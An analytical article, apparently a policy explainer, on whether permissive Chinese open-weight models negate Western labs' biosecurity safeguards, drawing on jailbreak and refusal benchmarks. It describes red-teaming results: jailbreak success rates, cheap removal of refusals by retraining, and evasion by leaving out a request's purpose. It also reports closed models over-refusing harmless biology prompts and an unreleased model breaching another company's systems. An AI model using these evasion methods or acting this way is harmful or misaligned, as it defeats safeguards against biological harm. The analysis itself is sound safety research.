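# Do DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models undercut Western labs' biological safeguards?

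## Why one company's safeguards may fail if open models are as capable

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can provide a good deal of information about biology. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google try to stop people from using it to make weapons by training their models to refuse dangerous requests and running filters to catch those the models don't refuse. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu (GLM), release models that anyone can download for free and run without such filters. Critics ask what the Western filters achieve if someone they block can get much the same help from one of these models.

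### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then download, run and alter it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it only through an app or a paid interface. Sophie Kim's explainer for people in policy, *The Open-Weight Problem* (2026), starts with how this difference affects monitoring. Every question to a closed model passes through the developer, who can flag a suspicious pattern, but when someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, there is usually nobody to notice one.

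A developer trains a model-level safeguard into the model so that it refuses harmful requests. This safeguard is part of the weights, so an open-weight model can have one, but anyone who holds the weights can also train it away. Kim describes it as a thin layer over knowledge that the model still has, and notes that people already post copies with the layer removed. A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor that the developer runs around the model on its own servers, so people who download the weights do not get it.

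The developer of a closed model can also fix its safeguards after release. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) ran *BioTIER*, a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones, on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026 and again in July. Refusals of the dangerous questions rose by 28 percentage points because Google had begun blocking requests at the interface, a change that reached every user at once. If DeepSeek published a more cautious version of a model, existing copies of the old one would still work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible for this reason and emphasizes what developers do before release.

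### The argument

SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit behind the BioTIER test, put the conclusion bluntly in July 2026. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the protections on the best-guarded closed models give "little practical security if highly capable and permissive open-weight alternatives are freely available." The reasoning behind that sentence needs three premises:

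1. **Comparable help:** some open-weight model gives an attacker about as much help with biology as the closed model would.
2. **Weak safeguards:** that model has no effective safeguards, or the attacker can remove them.
3. **Switching:** an attacker whom the closed model blocks will find the open model and use it instead.

If all of these hold, the closed model's safeguards mostly change which model the attacker uses.

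The best-supported premise is that open models' safeguards are weak. OpenAI's researchers found that some further training of the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and left its abilities intact. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

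Almost all the evidence on switching is about models rather than people. Marshall and colleagues call the threat "model shopping" and argue that it takes no technical skill beyond knowing which models exist. The most permissive open-weight model in their test answered 95% of the dangerous questions by itself, and adding five more models raised the total only to 97.5%. This suggests switching would be easy for someone who tried, but nobody has measured how many blocked attackers would try.

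The hardest premise to settle is that open models provide as much help as closed ones. Marshall and colleagues scored whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct or useful, so a model could answer every question and still be a poor assistant. For this premise, SecureBio relies on an estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. That estimate is for general ability, and the lag in the skills a weapon-maker needs could be longer or shorter.

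### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much hangs on each premise. Suppose a closed model gives an attacker help worth C, and the best open-weight model gives help worth O. Safeguards on the closed model block a share b of attempts, and a share t of the blocked users switch to the open model. The rest give up. The average help that remains is then

(1 − b)C + btO.

The first term covers attempts that get past the safeguards, and the second covers blocked users who switch. If C = 10 and b = 0.9, every attempt would yield 10 without safeguards.

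| Open model's help (O) | Share who switch (t) | Help remaining | Help removed by safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8.2 | 18% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 72% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 54% |

A filter that blocks nine in ten attempts removes 18% of the help in one case and 72% in the other. The share removed is b(1 − tO/C), where b is the share of attempts blocked, t is the share of blocked users who switch to the open model, and O and C are the amounts of help the open and closed models give. If O is 8, C is 10 and everyone switches, raising b from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the share removed from 18% to just under 20%. By this measure, most of the work of perfecting a closed model's filter is wasted when the open model is nearly as good.

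The measure is crude, though, because it counts every unit of help equally, and a dangerous project may need some minimum amount. Suppose the minimum is 9. The closed model meets it and the open model, at 8, does not, so the safeguards stop nine in ten of the attempts that could have succeeded, compared with the table's figure of 18%. If the minimum is 7, both models meet it, and the safeguards prevent nothing if everyone switches to the open model. A modest gap between the models can therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on the minimum.

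### What safeguards still do

Safeguards on closed models can still help while the best closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can. Blocking the closed model keeps that ability out of reach, and a few months of delay gives governments and laboratories time to prepare other defences. But the lag protects only against new abilities. Once an open model passes the minimum that a project needs, the closed models' lead no longer matters. The lag is also short, averaging roughly three months by Kim's estimate, a little under SecureBio's figure. The House chairmen argue that the assumption of a six-month American lead has already failed in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build software exploits at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

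Safeguards also stop people who don't switch to an open model. In the table, halving the share who switch triples the benefit, from 18% to 54%. That share may be low among the people bioweapon safeguards chiefly target, who have modest training and may not know one model from another. According to Kim's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models and biosecurity, filters and refusal training on closed models can intercept most unsophisticated actors before they get anything they can use. But someone prepared to spend months on a weapon will presumably spend an afternoon looking for a model that answers, so these safeguards are most effective against the people who were least likely to succeed anyway.

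The formula includes the help an attacker gets but omits the chance of getting caught, which monitoring can increase. An attacker who tries a closed model before switching to an open one leaves a record with a company that can investigate. That record could be valuable even if the blocked request doesn't set the attacker back, but only if the attacker tries a closed model first and someone follows up the flag. As more people learn that companies keep records of closed-model use, careful attackers have more reason to start with a downloaded open model.

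### How Western developers have used the argument

Developers have put the same reasoning into their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards they require, to say that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." Under the conditions it attached, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

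The argument depends on the condition on overall risk. If a rival's model already provides the help, a lab adds little risk by loosening its own safeguards, so the condition gets easier to meet as rivals' models improve. The promise to stay more protective than rivals limits how far the lab can loosen its safeguards, but it allows weaker safeguards if rivals weaken theirs.

That wording may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its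 new training practices.

Anthropic went further, on a different matter, when it dropped a promise to pause in February 2026. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, the company undertook to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. One executive told TIME, in a remark that Semafor repeated, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers, and that if the careful ones stop, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The policy now lists what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of its promises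 still depend on rivals. For its most capable future models, Anthropic will match its competitors' protections if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show it has catastrophic risk under control, so one careless competitor at that level would release Anthropic from the promise.

Yet the bioweapon filters are on the unconditional list. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving them, along with its testing for jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse). It applied the argument to pausing but not to filters, probably because of cost. Explaining the February changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had put these safeguards in place by itself at reasonable cost. Removing even 18% of the help may be worth it if the safeguards are inexpensive, whereas a pause could make a company lose its place at the frontier.

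OpenAI has also compared its own model with rival models when deciding whether to release it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a well-funded attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained the model further to remove its refusals and raise its biology scores as far as they could, then compared it with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest, though often by a small margin. It was level with Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in protocols, and clearly ahead of all three on a new test of troubleshooting. On most tests it scored below OpenAI's closed model o3. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk to be small, and OpenAI released the original model.

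The comparison was uneven because the researchers did not give the Chinese models this extra training. They acknowledged that this understated the worst those models could do. The bias makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so it does not undermine their conclusion. They also raised a more difficult problem, which is that a series of releases could each add only a little but together bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

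Reflection AI, an American company, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses whether the release adds risk beyond what is already available, and compares Beam's biology capabilities with those of twelve other open models. Eight of them come from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. Another is gpt-oss, which OpenAI published partly because Chinese models were nearly as good, and which is now part of the case for publishing Beam. Beam scored highest on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, but Reflection still gave it the lowest-concern rating, "Limited", in part because four other models scored within a point of it.

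Reflection also ran a small trial of uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a dangerous task beyond what their other resources allow. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3 to write plans for a hypothetical biological task, and an expert scored the plans. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but seventeen of the twenty people scored zero and a single Kimi user scored 56. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. A safer conclusion would be that the groups were too small to tell, and the score of 56 is hard to dismiss when the worry is about rare individuals.

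*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also objects that a comparison made on the day a model is released cannot establish how much harm will follow, because users keep modifying the model afterwards.

### Proposed remedies

People who accept the argument mostly want to change the open models, or the terms on which developers release them. Marshall and colleagues propose a shared definition of dangerous biological content and a minimum standard of refusal for all frontier developers. If every capable model refused a question, an attacker would gain nothing by switching models. Anthropic would like outside bodies to judge developers' safety arguments and countries to harmonise their rules. OpenAI has promised to build voluntary standards with other leading labs and to press for compatible international ones. But O in the formula is the help from the best permissive model,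 so a standard that all but one of the capable developers adopt may barely reduce O. Open-weight models would also have to keep meeting the standard after people retrain them.

One safeguard that might survive in open models is removing dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. Kim describes an experiment called Deep Ignorance that tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filtered models did little better than chance on questions about biological risk, and they stayed well below unfiltered ones even after further training on the missing subject. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed. However, the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, for example through a search tool. OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut back other biology material,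 but Wallace and colleagues found the model about as good at biology as a comparable one without the cutback. OpenAI's measures were milder than those in Deep Ignorance, and nobody yet knows how well the stricter kind works on very large models.

*Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report, proposes release tiers in which a developer must show that a model is safe before publishing its weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a possible outcome in which some weights go only to verified users for approved purposes. Such a scheme binds only the developers who join it or whose governments impose it.

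Kim describes four classes of action the United States could take in response to Chinese developers who do neither. All but the class she labels Level 4 would apply only if the US government concluded that open-weight models pose an unacceptable risk, for instance after standardised tests of what they can do. She hopes better safeguards on the models themselves will make all of these actions unnecessary.

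The House chairmen set no such condition. Their recommendations come under five headings: build an American alternative, find out where Chinese models are running, share threat information and strengthen defences, penalise illicit extraction, and set durable rules with allies. The Record, a security news outlet, reported that they would also bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their main concern is that American companies will come to depend on Chinese technology, and much of the programme would do little to stop an attacker who has downloaded a model. Chinese models barred from federal contracts would still be available online, and people could also remove the safeguards from an American open-weight alternative. The measures against extraction could affect biological risk. The chairmen contend that much of China's apparent progress comes from harvesting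 the outputs of American models through fraudulent accounts. If they are right, stopping it would slow the growth of O and lengthen the lag, though only for models that Chinese developers have yet to release.

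## What Anthropic and Cisco reported about DeepSeek in early 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. Within weeks, two American companies reported that little or nothing stopped it from answering harmful requests. Anthropic tested DeepSeek's models on biological weapons, while Cisco, a networking company that also sells security software, ran a general jailbreak test. Commentators have sometimes attributed Cisco's percentages to Anthropic's bioweapons test, for which Anthropic gave no numbers.

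### Amodei's remarks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's finding in a February 2025 interview on the ChinaTalk podcast. He said Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that can't be found on Google or easily found in textbooks. DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other the company had tested, he said, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information."

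Amodei did not say which DeepSeek model he meant, what the questions were, how the model scored or which models it did worse than. His answer also did not separate whether the model could produce hard-to-find information from whether it would refuse to. He was clear that it had "no blocks", but listeners could not tell how much of the information was correct or useful.

Amodei then said he did not think the models of that time were "literally dangerous in this way", though he thought they might be later that year or the year after. People who repeat the remark usually leave out this qualification. He advised DeepSeek to take the risks seriously, and said elsewhere in the interview that he would be happy for it to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

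He also called the availability of DeepSeek's weights mostly a "red herring". He was talking then about business and the cost of serving customers, but when Schneider asked about governments' worries, he said that the security difference between open and closed models was also somewhat overblown. He cared about how powerful the model was, and did not want China to get a very powerful one, whether by theft or by open release. A weaker one did not concern him either way. That is consistent with the idea that a dangerous project needs some minimum amount of help.

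Amodei favoured export controls as the remedy. One law can bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, so each can take precautions knowing that the others must do the same. Nobody can impose such a law on both the United States and China, and he was sceptical of voluntary cooperation, though he thought it worth trying. Limiting China's supply of chips could give American developers a lead of up to two years, and they might use six months of it to make their systems safe. He thought the controls could keep a company from getting a million chips, though he did not expect them to stop it from getting the tens of thousands that DeepSeek reportedly had.

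Amodei worried that American developers could not be careful if China caught up, which is a different argument from the claim that Chinese models cancel out Western safeguards. Export controls might slow DeepSeek's next model, but they don't affect the copies of R1 that people have already downloaded. He also suggested selling China access to American models for work such as drug development while blocking questions about weapons. Blocking those questions would be useful only if China had no equally good model of its own.

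### The figures Anthropic gave the government

In a submission to the White House on 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) identified the model as R1 and reported that it had answered most questions about biological weaponization, even ones with a clearly malicious purpose. This is a weaker claim than "no blocks whatsoever". Anthropic also wrote that DeepSeek "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities", whereas its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of bioweapons development. By Anthropic's account, then, the American model was more capable of assisting with bioweapons than the Chinese one.

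Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave figures to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, described a test of 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization that experts had rated as concerning. R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update, refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that size, even with so few questions.

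But the Claude models also answered about half the questions. In a written question after the hearing, Representative Haley Stevens assumed that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests", but Clark's counts do not support this. Clark also did not say whether the counts for Claude included any system-level filters. If they did not, Claude might have refused ordinary users more often than the test recorded.

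The bigger difference was in ability. On a set of pandemic-pathogen evaluations scored out of 100, the original R1 got about 17 and the update about 22. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, got about 50, and Claude Sonnet 4, from May, got over 80. On most of Anthropic's other biodefence tests, R1-0528 did no better than a Claude model seven months older. Clark estimated that, across all the national-security tests he described, each version of R1 was about six months behind the American frontier at release.

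If help were proportional to the pathogen scores, R1-0528 would offer a little over a quarter of the help that Sonnet 4 does. A filter on Sonnet 4 that blocked nine in ten attempts would then remove about 65% of the help even if every blocked user switched to R1-0528, compared with 18% in the earlier example, where the open model was nearly as good. Nobody has shown that help is proportional to these scores, but the gap between the two models' scores is large enough to count against the premise that DeepSeek offered comparable help in mid-2025.

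However, on the hardest questions in one test of biological weaponization, the R1 models beat the newest Claude models, and both beat human experts. Clark called this an interesting exception and gave no scores. The result deserves more attention than that, because an attacker most needs help with the parts that are too hard to do alone, and an average over many tests can hide a model's strength in those parts.

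In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the committee's follow-up questions, Clark (2025) repeated that R1, compared with American models, "rarely refused" questions on dangerous national-security subjects. He also wrote that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks", but warned that models like R1-0528 could assist attackers with requests that a properly safeguarded model would refuse. This warning is the closest Anthropic came to arguing that a blocked attacker can switch to R1, and it fits poorly with Clark's own assessment of the models' capabilities. On Anthropic's evidence, an attacker who switched would not have gained much in 2025.

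Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and it used these findings to argue for export controls and more government testing. It also kept the test questions private. Clark argued that developers could game public tests, and publishing good bioweapons questions would also be risky. Those are fair reasons, but outsiders cannot check the comparison without the questions.

### How Anthropic has rated its own models since

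Amodei had guessed that models might become dangerous within a year or two. In May 2025, three months after the interview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections designed to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic added them as a precaution, since it had not determined that the model's abilities required them.

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September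 Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating, again with some uncertainty.

Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but doubted that Anthropic's methods would give advance warning of a sudden jump. He quotes mixed evidence from the company. In an exercise where teams worked with the model, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The public gets the same model, with biology safeguards, under the name Fable 5.2. Organisations must apply for the more permissive Mythos version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

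By Anthropic's account, R1's willingness to answer did little harm in early 2025 because its answers were not good enough to be dangerous. Anthropic now believes that its safeguards stop its own models from giving real help with known weapons. An open-weight model that had the abilities of Mythos 5.1 and refused as rarely as R1 did would be far more worrying than R1 was.

### Cisco's jailbreak test

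Cisco published its test on 31 January 2025. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a security firm that Cisco had bought, drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests. They ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each prompt. They set the models to temperature 0, which makes a model always pick its most likely next word, so that the results would be easier to reproduce. Software checked whether the model had refused, and people verified the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

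The program succeeded on all 50 prompts with R1, so R1's attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a jailbreak got it to answer, was 100%. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment (Stuart Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*).

The table gives the results for R1 and four competing models. The last column gives a 95% interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with the count from a sample of only 50 prompts.

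| Model | Developer | Weights | Successful jailbreaks out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Open | 48 | 96% | 86–100% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Closed | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Closed | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Closed | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

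Cisco also tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* puts the model's attack success rate somewhere between 36% and 96%.

R1 and Llama differed by only two prompts, although headlines focused on R1's 100%. If the two models were equally easy to jailbreak and two of their hundred combined attempts failed, both failures would fall on the same model about half the time. So the test gives no good reason to think that R1 was weaker than Llama. R1 did worse than GPT-4o by more than chance would readily explain, and much worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. A reader in early 2025 could fairly conclude that some American models resisted this jailbreak far better than R1, but not that American models in general did, since the program succeeded against two of them at least 86% of the time.

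### What the result shows about biology

Cisco's test contains very little biology. Its 50 prompts covered six categories of harm, and TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* lists chemical and biological prompts as a single category. If the categories were equal in size, that one would have about eight prompts, some purely chemical. Eight successful attacks out of eight would be consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 63% to 100%.

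In Cisco's breakdown by category, R1, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o reportedly did equally badly on the chemical and biological prompts. If so, someone with this jailbreak had no need to switch from GPT-4o to R1. The three models could still differ considerably, since there were so few prompts, but there would be no evidence of a difference in Cisco's data.

Like BioTIER, Cisco's test counted answers without grading how useful they were. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* overview explains that the benchmark measures refusal, using a classifier to label each reply safe or unsafe. Cisco's 100% result therefore doesn't indicate whether R1 knew anything dangerous. Anthropic's pathogen scores are better evidence of that, even though they are secret.

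Jailbreak resistance also matters less for R1 than for a closed model, because anyone with R1's weights could have trained away its refusals even if it had blocked all of Cisco's attempts. The scores are therefore a better measure of the closed models' real protection than of R1's.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", naming reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation (in which the model checks its own written reasoning) and distillation. Cisco did not test this, which would have required comparing versions of a model that differed only in how DeepSeek trained them. Its results also cast doubt on parts of the claim. The most resistant model, o1-preview, is also a reasoning model, so step-by-step reasoning does not by itself ruin a model's safeguards. Cisco describes distillation as the way DeepSeek made smaller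 models from the large one, and making them could not have weakened the original. DeepSeek may simply have put little effort into teaching R1 to refuse.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a product called AI Defense, used a similar method for this test, and ended its summary by urging businesses to buy third-party protection. Anyone with a comparable jailbreak program could check the count of 50 for a small sum, so Cisco's interest is no reason to doubt it. But that interest is a reason to be cautious about the framing, which made a weakness that R1 shared with Llama sound peculiar to DeepSeek. When Cisco later tested eight open-weight models, it got disallowed answers from Western models as well as Chinese ones, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

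## What later tests show about refusals and capability in biology

By 2026 several groups were testing Chinese models on biology, which Cisco's 2025 jailbreak test had barely covered. They measured refusal rates and biological knowledge separately, and the two sets of results support different conclusions.

### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* in 2026. GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones. It also gave more of the detail the questions asked for.

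CAISI wrote the questions and keeps them private. Software graded whether each response fully complied and how much relevant detail it contained, but not whether the detail was accurate.

CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without filters, as an attacker could. It tested the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic as the public gets them, with the companies' filters on. This is the right comparison for judging which models are easier to misuse, but it can't show which developer did better at training its model to refuse, because the filters may account for much of the gap.

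Other tests suggest that they sometimes do. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous questions on BioTIER before Google's filtering, slightly less than the best open-weight model did. The filtering raised its refusal rate by 28 points. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of OpenAI's model, with the biology filters off, refused only 2.1% of requests on one hazardous task. The versions with production safeguards refused all of them, and OpenAI fixed the unfiltered version after SecureBio reported the problem.

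CAISI calls its result for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on misuse because it used only prompts to get answers and did not test a copy with the refusals removed. Published jailbreaks did not help much and often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so the model may be reasonably resistant to misuse by someone who only knows how to paste in a prompt.

### BioTIER

SecureBio's BioTIER gives actual percentages and covers far more models. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers:

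- **Catastrophe avoidance** has 249 prompts on the narrow set of topics that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse to discuss with almost anyone.
- **Biomedical dual-use research** has 149 prompts on work that verified scientists should be able to ask about but general users should not.
- **Related biology** has 144 prompts on harmless or borderline topics that a model should always answer.

Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers, without jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the 398 prompts in the first two tiers. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused the most, at 47.1%. GLM-5.2 refused 33.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 each refused less than 30%, and the older DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the fewest, at 5.6%.

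Some Western models also scored low. Models from the French company Mistral and Google's Gemini 2.5 series refused only about one dangerous prompt in ten, and Meta's Llama 3.3 refused less than 30%. Scores differed more between the newest closed models and nearly all others than between Chinese and Western models. Even the four Claude models with the highest scores answered most of the prompts on one catastrophe-avoidance theme, and most of the 52 models answered all of them.

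Models with high refusal rates can also refuse prompts they should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of such prompts, while most models answered more than 98%. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) still found this trade-off that autumn. From early October to early November, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the dangerous prompts. It answered just 37.3% of the harmless and borderline ones in late October and 56.7% a week later. Over the same period, refusals of dangerous prompts by xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio attributes both changes to system-level safeguards. The difference between a closed model and a downloaded one can therefore change within weeks.

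The finding that no open-weight model refused even half of the dangerous prompts is also out of date. In Reflection's own run of BioTIER, its open-weight model Beam refused 64.6% of them, and another open model, Muse Glimmer, refused 77.1%. These figures are probably a little higher than SecureBio would have measured, because Reflection used different software graders, including gpt-oss-120B. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists a refusal rate of 61.3% for gpt-oss-120B itself, about 14 points more than SecureBio measured. If Beam's score is inflated by the same amount, SecureBio would measure about 50%.

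The ranking within Reflection's run is more reliable, because the same graders scored every model. None of the eight Chinese models refused more than 35.9%. Beam still answered 97.2% of the harmless prompts, so an open-weight developer can train a model to refuse considerably more than the Chinese models do without making it much less useful to biologists.

### Refusing what sounds dangerous

In *Security Stress Test*, a report from the safety research group FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but almost none under adversarial testing. Its refusal of direct requests is a change from early 2025, when Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had no blocks at all. Its compliance under adversarial testing is not much of a change, since CAISI found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests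 under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models, though those requests were not specifically about biology.

The same DeepSeek model refused everything in FAR.AI's direct test but less than 30% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, with no jailbreak in either case. The most likely explanation is that the prompts were worded differently. BioTIER deliberately varied how openly a prompt showed its purpose, and placed some requests inside ordinary research scenarios. A model that has learned to react to obviously malicious phrasing will miss many of those.

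GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern in cybersecurity. CAISI found that it refused most requests with a stated malicious purpose but never refused to develop a working software exploit when no such purpose was stated. In biology, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. So an attacker may not need a jailbreak for these models if they leave out their purpose.

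Western safeguards can fail too. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Cisco's 2026 attacks on 15 models from five American companies succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. Someone blocked by one closed model could try another at the upper end of that range, although the company running it might notice.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

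Published estimates of the capability lag run from about four months to about eight. They differ partly because they compare different things.

The longest comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

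p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together from the test results, then rescales the abilities so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving.

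CAISI's estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's own figures, which put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on, while DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. In cybersecurity, its closest match was Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of four months. SecureBio also uses a four-month lag for open models in general, but that figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, which compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones.

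None of these numbers measures a lag in biology. CAISI's suite for V4 Pro gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and had no dedicated biology test. Its results by subject suggest that the average could mislead. On a test of converting software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On two science tests that include some biology, V4 Pro scored 74% and 90%, compared with 79% and 96% for GPT-5.5. V4 Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on both science tests, and Opus 4.6 was only about two months old.

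That looks like a much shorter lag in science than in general, but the evidence is weak. Strong models bunch together near the top of an easy test, and short questions with definite answers are a poor measure of how well a model can help somebody through a laboratory problem. The test could also overstate the lag. A lag in months doesn't measure how much ability a model lacks. Clark estimated that R1-0528 was only about six months behind overall, but its pathogen score was about a quarter of the newest Claude's.

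### Direct biology scores

Reflection ran SecureBio's biology benchmarks on both Beam and the Chinese models. Three of the four tests below use questions with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The fourth, World-Class Biology, requires written answers to research problems. The table gives the highest score by a Chinese model on each test, beside SecureBio's reference score for human experts.

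| Test | Subject | Best Chinese model | Score | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | Kimi K3 | 59.3% | 33% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | Kimi K3 | 47.9% | 14% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, version 2 | Practical virology | GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens of concern | GLM-5.2 | 60.7% | 31% |

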